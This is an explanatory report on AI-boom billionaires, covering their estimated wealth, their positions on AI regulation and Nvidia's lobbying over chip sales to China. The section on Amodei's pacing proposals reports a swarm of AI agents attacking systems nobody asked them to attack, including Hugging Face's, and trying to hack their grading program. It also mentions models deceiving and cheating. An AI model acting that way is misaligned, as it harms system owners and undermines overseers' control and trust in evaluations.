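# Billionaires made by the AI boom and their influence on AI policy

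## Who the AI billionaires are and how their wealth is counted

AI billionaires are people worth at least $1 billion who made their fortunes mainly from artificial intelligence (AI), or whose existing fortunes multiplied because of the AI boom. They include makers of AI chips, founders of labs that build AI models, owners of firms that rent out computing power or prepare training data, and a group of founders in China. Some now try to influence how governments regulate AI. It is hard to tell from wealth rankings how much they could spend on this, because very little of their wealth is cash.

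### How the trackers arrive at a figure

Two American news organisations, Bloomberg and Forbes, keep the best-known rankings of billionaires. Bloomberg recalculates its Billionaires Index every trading day, while Forbes publishes an annual list in March and running estimates in between. Both multiply the share of a company that a person owns by the company's value. They use the stock market price for listed companies and generally use the valuation that investors agreed to in the last funding round for private ones, which may be more than a year old. They then add other assets and deduct something for debts, taxes or the difficulty of selling a large private stake. The result is mostly paper wealth, meaning the value of shares that the owner has not sold and often cannot yet sell.

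The calculation is easiest to follow at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The company began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after selling shares at $83 each. The offering raised $81.3 billion at first and about $93.5 billion once the underwriting banks had bought more shares, a record according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*. A company that lists must publish a prospectus stating what its insiders own. According to FutureSearch (2026), a company that builds AI research agents, the final prospectus shows that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, held 237.3 million shares after the offering. At the first day's closing price of $97.17, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026), those shares were worth about $23.1 billion.

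That figure excludes 4.6 million shares in a donor-advised fund, a charitable account, which Amodei votes only by proxy. It also excludes the roughly 3.4 million shares that Amodei sold in the offering for about $280 million before tax. Amodei can spend that money, but the other shares are paper wealth because the founders may not sell for 365 days. All seven founders have also made a non-binding pledge to give away 80% of their equity, which the trackers' figures do not deduct. The estimates also change with the share price. 钛媒体's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*, a bulletin from a Chinese technology news site, puts the shares at $114.44 at 9:47 a.m. New York time on 4 December, shortly after a record of $124.17. At $114.44, the same 237.3 million shares are worth about $27.2 billion.

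Before Anthropic's listing, wealth trackers had to guess the size of the founders' stakes as well as the share price. Bloomberg had estimated each founder's wealth at about $8 billion, but raised the figure to more than $13 billion after the company's filing of 26 October showed that each owned about 1.4%, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic上市造富，7位联合创始人跻身全球300大富豪* (2026). The new estimate used the $965 billion valuation from Anthropic's last private funding round, so the increase reflected better information about the stakes rather than any gain in wealth. Less than four weeks later, CBS News put each founder's wealth at about $20 billion, based on the $83 offer price (*Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each*, 2026).

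The trackers' estimates of a billionaire's wealth can differ by billions of dollars when the company is private and has no recent funding round. Edwin Chen owns an estimated 75 to 82% of Surge AI, a data-labelling firm that organises people to write and grade the examples from which AI models learn. Surge grew without outside investors until mid-2025 and has no confirmed funding round in 2026. FutureSearch reports that Bloomberg estimates Chen's wealth at $13 billion by valuing the company at about 13 times its 2024 revenue of $1.2 billion, while Forbes estimates his wealth at $18 billion, which implies a company worth about $24 billion. For Chen Tianshi, whose chip company Cambricon trades in Shanghai, the two estimates differ by only $0.1 billion.

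Estimates can also differ because of what they include. Liang Wenfeng founded the Chinese AI laboratory DeepSeek and the hedge fund High-Flyer. Bloomberg estimates his fortune at $37.9 billion, excluding High-Flyer's profits. Forbes estimates it at roughly $46 billion, apparently because it used the price of a second DeepSeek funding round that had not formally closed by mid-October.

### Why the counts differ

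The number of AI billionaires is as uncertain as their wealth. Forbes (2026) found at least 86 on its annual list, worth a combined $2.9 trillion as of 1 March, and Phoebe Liu's article on the newcomers reports that 45 of them had become billionaires within the past year. The Hurun Research Institute counted 114 for its rival list in the same month, 46 of them new, according to Pluboard's *World’s billionaires top 4,000 for first time* (2026). FutureSearch counts 60.

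Most of the difference between the two totals comes from people who were already rich. FutureSearch leaves out Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Tesla, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta because it considers their wealth incidental to AI. Its total is $463 billion for 148 people, including 88 who are not on its list of billionaires. Forbes's total is more than six times as large. The richest of Forbes's 45 newcomers had $18 billion, so the newcomers together had at most about $810 billion. The other 41 people Forbes counts must therefore hold over $2 trillion, which is possible only if they include the largest technology fortunes.

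There is a strong case for counting Huang as an AI billionaire. Spear's (2026) puts his fortune at $9.8 billion in 2020 and $154 billion in March 2026, and most of that growth came from demand for AI chips. Including Zuckerberg is more debatable because Meta made its money from social media and advertising before it spent heavily on AI. Musk falls between the two. SpaceX bought his AI company, xAI, at a $250 billion valuation in early 2026, but SpaceX also launches rockets and Tesla sells cars.

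FutureSearch's estimates also need some care because AI agents produced them. A team of agents listed about 150 prominent people in AI. One agent per person then searched the web for the size of the stake, the latest valuation, how much of the equity the person had fully earned, and any cash from past sales. A forecasting step turned this into a median and a range with an 80% chance of containing the true figure. The company then checked the results against Forbes, Bloomberg and Hurun, so a match between FutureSearch and Forbes is weak confirmation. Starting with prominent people also misses those who are rich but little known. Daniel Nadler, whose company OpenEvidence makes a search tool for doctors, had $7.6 billion on Forbes's March list but does not appear among the 60.

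The Swiss bank UBS looks at what wealthy risk-takers have invested in, without defining who counts as an AI billionaire. *There are now a record 3,300 billionaires in the world* (Hong, 2026) reports that UBS identified 440 "moonshot billionaires", people who put significant sums into ambitious and unproven technologies. They hold $5.6 trillion, and AI accounts for nearly 40% of it. That would be about $2.2 trillion, closer to Forbes's total than to FutureSearch's.

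### Who is who

The table groups the main people by where their money comes from. The amounts for Huang and for Larry Ellison of Oracle are Forbes's for 1 December, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Jensen Huang's Fortune Falls $44B* (2026) and the Ukrainian site InternetUA's *Маск збільшив статки до $890 млрд* (2026). FutureSearch's amounts are medians. A dash means there is no dated estimate for that person.

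| Source of wealth | Person | What they own | Estimated worth | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and cloud | Larry Ellison | Shares in Oracle, which rents out computing power | $150bn | 1 Dec 2026, Forbes via InternetUA |
| | Jensen Huang | Shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips | $133bn | 1 Dec 2026, Forbes via IBTimes UK |
| | Lisa Su | Shares in the chip maker AMD, as its chief executive | – | – |
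| | Hock Tan | Shares in the chip maker Broadcom, as its chief executive | – | – |
| | CoreWeave's founders, among them Michael Intrator | Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips | – | – |
| Labs and their backers | Anthropic's founders: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Chris Olah | 237 to 241 million Anthropic shares each | $23bn to $24bn each | 19 Nov 2026, FutureSearch |
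| | Greg Brockman | About 2.5 to 3% of OpenAI; shares in the payments firm Stripe | $26bn | 16 Oct 2026, FutureSearch |
| | Sam Altman | No direct OpenAI shares; about a third of the fusion company Helion; other investments | $3.4bn | 16 Oct 2026, FutureSearch |
| | Masayoshi Son | Shares in SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI | – | – |
| Data labelling | Edwin Chen | 75 to 82% of Surge AI | $16bn | 16 Oct 2026, FutureSearch |
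| | Alexandr Wang | About 15% of Scale AI, plus cash from its sale of shares to Meta | $3.3bn | 16 Oct 2026, FutureSearch |
| | Brendan Foody, Adarsh Hiremath, Surya Midha | Stakes in Mercor | $2.2bn each | 1 Mar 2026, Forbes |
| | Lucy Guo | A stake in Scale AI, as co-founder | $1.4bn | 1 Mar 2026, Forbes |
| Applications and defence | Cursor's founders: Michael Truell, Aman Sanger, Sualeh Asif, Arvid Lunnemark | About 17.5 million SpaceX shares each, from the sale of their AI coding company | $2.6bn each | 16 Oct 2026, FutureSearch |
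| | Aravind Srinivas | 10 to 11% of the AI search company Perplexity | $2.1bn | 16 Oct 2026, FutureSearch |
| | Alex Karp | Shares in Palantir, which sells data software to armies and companies | – | – |
| China | Liang Wenfeng | 78 to 82% of DeepSeek; most of High-Flyer | $44bn | 16 Oct 2026, FutureSearch |
| | Chen Tianshi | About 28% of the chip maker Cambricon | $25bn | 16 Oct 2026, FutureSearch |
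| | Yang Zhilin | 15 to 20% of Moonshot AI, maker of the Kimi models | $7.5bn | 16 Oct 2026, FutureSearch |
| | Liu Debing and Tang Jie | Shares in Zhipu AI, which trades in Hong Kong as Z.ai | $6.7bn and $1.8bn | 16 Oct 2026, FutureSearch |
| | Yan Junjie | About 25% of MiniMax | $1.8bn | 16 Oct 2026, FutureSearch |

Brockman, OpenAI's president, is much richer than Altman, who runs the company and is far better known, because Brockman owns part of OpenAI. He holds perhaps 3%, which would be worth about $25.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation investors gave the company in March 2026. In court in May 2026, he testified that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion. Altman has no direct stake, so OpenAI's rising value adds nothing directly to his fortune. His money is in Helion, Stripe, the longevity company Retro Biosciences and the proceeds of selling Reddit shares. FutureSearch puts those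 holdings at $7 billion to $9 billion at face value, but Forbes estimates his fortune at $3.2 billion and appears to discount the private holdings steeply. Altman is therefore an AI billionaire only in a loose sense, and a ranking by net worth would badly understate how much attention governments pay to him.

Anthropic's founders together own about $142 billion of the company at its 20 November price, less than half the $316 billion that Amazon and Google hold between them, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. But the founders control 50.1% of the shareholder vote.

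Scale AI, a data-labelling company like Surge, is one of the few cases where a large amount of paper wealth became cash. In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the company, valuing it at about $29 billion, and hired its founder, Wang, to lead Meta's Superintelligence Labs. Bloomberg values Wang's remaining stake alone at close to $5 billion, while Forbes puts his entire fortune at $3.2 billion. SpaceX, by contrast, bought Cursor for $60 billion entirely in shares, so Cursor's four founders still hold stock rather than cash, though their stock now has a daily market price.

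### The fall in AI shares

Fortunes counted at daily share prices can fall as well as rise. On 5 November 2026, Nvidia's shares fell 9.3% after Democrats won both houses of Congress in the US midterm elections and investors expected the new majorities to restrict the building of data centres. Huang lost $15.1 billion that day, which left him with $150.9 billion on Bloomberg's index, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang drops from world’s top 10 richest after Nvidia chips sell-off* (2026). Ellison lost $10.1 billion and Musk $79.7 billion. The 500 people on the index lost a combined $185 billion.

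The selling continued, and US share indexes hit seven-month lows on Anthropic's first day of trading (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Nvidia fell another 14% the next day (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*). By 1 December, Forbes ranked Huang 14th with $133 billion. He had lost about $44 billion since the start of November, which implies that Forbes had put his wealth at around $177 billion then. Fear of regulation cannot explain all of this, because investors also had a worry specific to Nvidia: Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November and returned on 23 November (24 Канал, 2026, *Хуанг втратив місце в топ-10 списку Forbes*).

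Not every AI fortune shrank. Forbes put Musk's at $890 billion at the end of November, $22 billion more than at the start of the month, despite the losses of 5 November. In China the large changes came earlier and in opposite directions. Forbes put Yan Junjie of MiniMax at $7.2 billion on 1 March, shortly after the company listed in Hong Kong. By 16 October the shares had lost well over half of their mid-June price, and FutureSearch put him at $1.8 billion. Liang Wenfeng's fortune quadrupled over roughly the same period. *AI boom creates wealth at record pace* (Ngo, 2026) cites a Forbes figure of $11.5 billion for him at the turn of the year, compared with roughly $46 billion in October. His company, DeepSeek, had raised outside money for the first time in June, which gave the trackers a price to use.

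So someone with a net worth of $20 billion does not necessarily have $20 billion to spend on politics, and that net worth may fall by a quarter within a month. The losses of 5 November also show how much these owners have at stake in public decisions, since the prospect of limits on data centres cut their fortunes by billions of dollars in a day. They can influence such decisions in three main ways: by arguing in public about what AI will do and which rules it needs, by gaining direct access to governments, and by giving money to election campaigns and causes.

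## What they say about AI risk and which rules they want

AI billionaires who speak about regulation mostly hold one of two positions. Some want light rules, with companies building AI fast under a few national rules that override state laws. Others want binding rules that give developers of frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) legal duties such as outside testing, and think developers should slow down where the risk requires it. Chip makers, investors and defence contractors lean towards light rules, while Anthropic's founders want binding ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI has moved between the two. His colleague Greg Brockman helps pay for the campaign for light rules, but in November 2026 he co-signed a call to limit how capable AI becomes.

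### The case for light rules

Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang believes that warnings about AI do harm. On the podcast *No Priors* in January 2026, he said that respected people had "done a lot of damage" with a "doomer narrative". He argues that frightened people invest less in AI, including in the work that makes it safer and more useful.

On employment, Huang distinguishes the purpose of a job from its tasks. A radiologist's purpose is to diagnose disease, and reading scans is one of the tasks. AI now reads many scans well, yet hospitals still want more radiologists, because faster reading lets them treat more patients. Huang uses this example to answer people like Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. The example shows that a job can survive when a machine takes over one of its tasks, but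 it is weaker evidence about AI that can do most of them.

Huang also objects to state laws. In Washington in December 2025, he said state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt and create a national security problem. A month earlier, he told the *Financial Times* that China was "going to win the AI race", partly because American states might write fifty different sets of rules. He soon softened this claim, saying China was "nanoseconds behind".

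The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, have developed the argument about cost furthest. They argue that a company that offers a model online offers it in every state, so it must follow every state's laws or build to the strictest. A large company can hire lawyers for that, but a start-up with ten employees cannot. *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024) calls bad government policy the main threat to small technology companies. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Andreessen adds the moral argument that AI will save lives, so slowing it down will lead to deaths. He has also called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk of all. Brockman, who funds the same super PAC (a political committee that can spend without limit on elections), is milder and has said that supporting AI does not mean opposing regulation.

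Alex Karp of Palantir applies the argument about rivals to weapons. In *The Technological Republic* (2025), he and Nicholas Zamiska argue that Silicon Valley's engineers owe a debt to the country that made their success possible, but have spent their talent on shopping and social media instead of its defence. They expect software to replace nuclear weapons as the main deterrent to war. They argue that if America's adversaries will build AI weapons whatever Americans decide, refusing to build them only weakens democracies. This argument would lose much of its force if rival states could agree on limits and check that each side kept to them, as they have for some nuclear weapons.

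Larry Ellison and Masayoshi Son have said less about regulation than about the world they expect. At a meeting with financial analysts in September 2024, Ellison, Oracle's co-founder, described police body cameras that never switch off and AI that watches the footage and reports problems. With this constant recording and reporting, he said, "citizens will be on their best behavior". The most defensible part of the idea is that AI would also report officers' misconduct, which would restrain the police. But Ellison did not explain who would control the recordings, and whether such a system protects or intimidates citizens depends on that.

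Son, the head of SoftBank, predicts both artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at most intellectual work, and superintelligence, which would far exceed human abilities. In October 2023 he expected AGI within ten years. A year later he expected it in two to three years, and in February 2025 he said it would come even sooner. His forecast for superintelligence changed much less. In June 2024 he predicted AI 10,000 times smarter than humans within a decade, and that October he predicted it for 2035.

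### Amodei's case for binding rules

Amodei has long argued that AI is both very promising and dangerous, but he did not ask for a slowdown until September 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, found Amodei's January essay more valuable for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that political institutions could not keep up with AI, which in four years had gone from hardly being able to program to producing most of the leading labs' code.

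Amodei (2026) explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that two developments then changed his mind. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program grading their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

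In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models show deception and cheating that researchers can examine, so he now believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still rejects a full stop, calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose AI's benefits.

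That second essay, published on 30 November, outlines a law with five parts. The law would require companies to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents to the public. Anthropic had already supported such assessments for models on sale. Extending them to internal use matters because a lab can use an unreleased model to help develop the next one.

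Government agencies, or organisations they license, would also test frontier models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, supports this power. But in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he doubts that any procedure can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature.

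Under the third proposal, independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee. They would check whether the company's safety practices are adequate and whether it follows them. Amodei points to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Without such checks, no lab could tell whether its rivals were keeping to an agreed pace.

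The fourth proposal is a waiting period. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei prefers this to a ban because recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree. Labs have used AI for years on routine work such as writing code to filter data. At the extreme, a model could build its successor with no human involvement or understanding. A waiting period would let routine work continue with older models while people study the new one.

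The last proposal is to limit the pace of AI development as a whole. Amodei would block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland would prefer to cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. A cap does not require judging whether a particular model is safe, which Lifland considers the hardest judgement to make.

Amodei disagrees most clearly with the light-rules camp about federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same matter. He wants any federal act to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", according to a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He would let states go further in most areas, and a company that obeyed the act could still have to pay for harm it caused through carelessness.

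Anthropic has begun to apply weaker versions of these rules to itself. It delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if its security and safety work falls short. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models and will wait 14 days before using a new one for research into better models.

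Lifland's group modelled how much time these steps would buy:

| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days, required by law from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days, adopted throughout the period of fastest progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The later start to pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this. All of the figures are very uncertain, but they suggest that Amodei's proposals would gain months, while he wants a year or two. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compared the September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the 14-day promise, Häggström (2026) revised the slower speed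 to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

Other Anthropic founders have made related arguments. In an October 2025 essay, Jack Clark described advanced AI as a "real and mysterious creature", because developers grow these systems through training and do not fully understand the result. Jared Kaplan told *The Guardian* in December 2025 that humanity would have to decide by 2030 whether to let AI systems train themselves, which he called the "ultimate risk". Daniela Amodei, the company's president, focuses more on the market. She argues that customers will prefer the safer product, and has compared publishing a model's failures to a carmaker publishing crash test results.

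### Altman, Wang and Liang

Altman's position has changed the most. In May 2023 he told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to take the licence away. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that when Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September 2026, Altman agreed within hours. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the general direction of Amodei's call.

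On 30 November Altman and Brockman went further with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Labs would have to prove that their safeguards work before each increase in capability. Altman said in a statement that the limits could rise as confidence in safety grows and human abilities improve (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). He and Brockman think even a perfectly aligned system, one that does what people intend, could escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. This differs from the usual worry that AI will pursue the wrong goals. But they also want to keep building smarter AI, and they have not said what the first limit should be.

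In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, took out a newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America "must win the AI war". In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published two months later, Wang, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt argued against racing to build superintelligence. They reason that a state that built it first would either dominate the others or lose control of it. Either outcome would threaten its rivals' survival, so the rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, first with cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, with strikes on data centres. Each state, expecting this, would hold back. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

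The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak in one respect. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after a visible attack, but this version requires rivals to act beforehand, when they can only guess how close a project is. Progress that comes from better algorithms is hard to detect by satellite. The theory does reconcile Wang's two messages, since he and his co-authors want America to compete on chips and military uses of AI but avoid a crash programme to build superintelligence.

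Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek rarely speaks in public. In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet *Waves*, he said that AGI might take two, five or ten years but would arrive in our lifetimes. He wanted China to contribute original research after decades of building on other countries' inventions. He defended publishing models for anyone to download, arguing that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage and that openness attracts talent. He added that the American ban on exports of advanced chips was DeepSeek's problem, and that money never had been. The company has since sounded more worried about AI's social effects. Chen Deli, a DeepSeek researcher, told a conference in Wuzhen in November 2025 that AI could take over much of human work within 10 to 20 years, and that technology companies should warn the public.

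### Whether the views serve their holders' businesses

David Sacks, a technology investor who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that benefits the companies it is supposed to restrain. Risk assessments and audits cost about the same for large and small companies. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb", Sacks wrote in a response that VandeHei and Allen quote, adding that the plan could not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. He had made a broader accusation in September, when he suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose departure set off the new debate on AI reform (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

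Amodei answered an earlier version of the charge in October 2025. He said that Anthropic had supported a California safety law that exempts companies with annual revenue under $500 million from its main requirements, and that harming start-ups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers. The November plan likewise covers frontier models, which few small companies train. Sacks's objection is therefore weak against a waiting period for a handful of labs, though it would be strong against a law that covered every model. Lawmakers could still choose the wrong threshold, and safety advocates do worry about smaller models that anyone can download and alter.

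A charge that is harder to dismiss is that an agreed pace could protect whichever company is ahead. Amodei, Anthropic's chief, wrote in September that coordination would give labs time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The media scholar Dave Karpf accepts that the concern may be sincere, but he points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed to slow everyone down. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also wants regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

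Those on the other side also have financial interests in the positions they take. Nvidia sells more chips when companies build faster, and Huang's losses in November came partly from investors' fear of limits on data centres. Andreessen Horowitz owns shares in many of the start-ups that new rules would burden. Karp argues for military AI, which Palantir sells. Ellison's surveillance system would need the databases and computing power that Oracle provides, and Son's forecasts help to justify SoftBank's investment in OpenAI. Huang's warnings about China are also hard to reconcile with his wish to sell chips there. Scissors and Wong (2026) argue in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while it protects loopholes for China to exploit.

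This side replies that its interests are spread more widely. Nvidia benefits when thousands of companies build AI, and venture investors need newcomers to be able to challenge the largest labs. Huang turned the accusation on Amodei at a Paris conference in June 2025, saying that Amodei considered AI so dangerous that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called that an "outrageous lie".

Nearly everyone's opinion fits their business, so the fit alone cannot show who is sincere. People also choose their businesses because of what they believe. Amodei was working on AI safety in 2016, about five years before Anthropic existed, and Palantir served intelligence agencies long before AI sharply raised the value of Karp's shares. A position that costs its holder money would be better evidence. Anthropic's delay and paused releases are some evidence of this kind, although its shares were up about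 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced his plan. Altman's record is harder to interpret. He asked for licences when OpenAI had a clear lead and opposed pre-approval when competition had grown, but his latest proposal would restrain his own company too.

### Where the two sides disagree on the facts

Much of the dispute is about how likely severe harm is. In September 2025 Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, and he maintains that the right choices can make the risks very small. Huang treats such scenarios as science fiction. No experiment can settle the probability of something that has never happened, but Amodei's warning about a swarm of AI agents that could take over the internet includes a date, and by September 2027 it should be clear whether agents have that ability. If no attack happens, that could mean either that the fear was exaggerated or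 that the precautions worked.

They also disagree about whether a slowdown would hand the lead to China. Huang and Andreessen assume that Chinese labs would gain whatever time American labs lost. Amodei thinks America's lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions if the country keeps its export controls on chips, and Liang's complaint about the chip ban gives that view some support. Lifland disagrees with both views. He thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead, so the United States would have to reach an agreement with China.

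The remaining disagreement is over whether companies can police themselves. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Supporters of light rules say such promises avoid the cost and delay of legislation. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answers that only a law can bind every company, and Anthropic's own conduct supports him. He recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry,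 but Anthropic has committed itself to 14 days while its competitors remain free not to wait at all.

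## What access to governments has won them

Several AI billionaires meet heads of government in person, and decisions worth billions of dollars to them have sometimes followed within days. Showing that the meetings caused the decisions is harder. The best test is Nvidia's chip sales to China, because Jensen Huang lobbied throughout, and the US government sometimes ruled for him and sometimes against him.

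### From the H20 to the H200

In 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences to sell certain advanced chips to China. Nvidia later designed a weaker chip, the H20, that it could sell there within the limits. In early April 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, President Trump's Florida club, where a seat reportedly cost $1 million. NPR reported on 9 April that the White House had then dropped a plan to restrict the H20. But officials told Nvidia that same day that it would need a licence to sell the chip to China, according to the company's filing with the US securities regulator. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on chips it could no longer deliver. Huang's access to Trump did not outweigh other pressures on the White House. Trump was raising tariffs on Chinese goods to 145% that month, and the success of the Chinese AI company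 DeepSeek had alarmed Congress.

Huang met Trump again on 10 July. Four days later, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to license the H20. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* dates the reversal to three months after the halt. The timing suggests that Huang's case helped, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the chips were part of a deal in which China resumed exporting rare-earth magnets. American carmakers and arms manufacturers needed those magnets, so Washington had a reason to allow the sales whether or not Huang asked.

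Huang's influence is clearer in the revenue-sharing deal of August 2025. Trump said he had demanded 20% of Nvidia's H20 revenue from China and that Huang had bargained him down to 15%. The chip maker AMD accepted the same rate for its sales. But Chinese regulators questioned the H20's security and discouraged companies from buying it, and Nvidia reported H20 sales of only about $50 million in the quarter to October. On those sales, Huang's five-point reduction was worth about $2.5 million.

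The next decision was a much larger concession. The H200 is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that it was almost six times as powerful as the H20. Huang met Trump on 3 December 2025, and on 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds. Trump called the payment a tariff, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The US constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the chips had to enter the United States on their way to China and be taxed as imports. In January 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to consider licences for the H200 and similar chips case by case.

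Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes the arrangement as brokered by Huang and Trump. Trump also had diplomatic reasons. He had met President Xi Jinping in South Korea in October and said afterwards that they had discussed Chinese purchases of American chips, though not Blackwell. He could offer the H200 to preserve the trade truce and cite the revenue from the 25%. In the same month Congress left out of its annual defence bill a measure requiring chip makers to serve American customers before Chinese ones. Huang had opposed the measure, but so had the White House.

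### Whether selling chips helps or harms the United States

Huang's argument depends on software as much as on chips. Most AI developers write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and switching to another maker's chips means rewriting and retesting much of their code. He argues that Chinese developers strengthen an American platform as long as they use Nvidia, but that if they cannot, they will write for Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, which could then sell the result to other countries. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he told the Senate Banking Committee that America does best when "the world’s AI infrastructure is built on American technology". He added that the United States should get the most advanced chips first and in the largest numbers. In April he had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be a disservice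 to the United States.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic believes chips are the United States' main advantage. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), he argued that China has engineers as good as America's but cannot make enough advanced chips, and that the best models would soon need millions of them. DeepSeek's cheap models did not change his mind. He reasoned that when training becomes more efficient, labs spend the savings on better models, so the side with more chips stays ahead. At Davos in January 2026, he compared selling the H200 to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The comparison exaggerates, since most work done on an H200 is harmless, but it shows how important he thinks the chips are.

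Huang and Amodei disagree about what China would do with the chips. Huang's plan works only if buying from Nvidia makes Chinese companies less eager to develop alternatives, and Beijing has shown little sign of letting that happen. It had been refusing most H200 deliveries, and the Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry. If China develops its own chips either way, selling it the H200 adds to its computing power without making it dependent on Nvidia, which supports Amodei's position.

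Amodei's argument also has a weakness, because it assumes that the controls keep chips out. On 3 December Huang told senators he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. According to Technopolis News, every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Blackwell chips that the United States never allowed China to buy. Leaks on that scale make the controls less effective, but they also suggest that Chinese labs still consider American chips worth the trouble, which is consistent with Amodei's view of their value.

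### Where sales stand in December 2026

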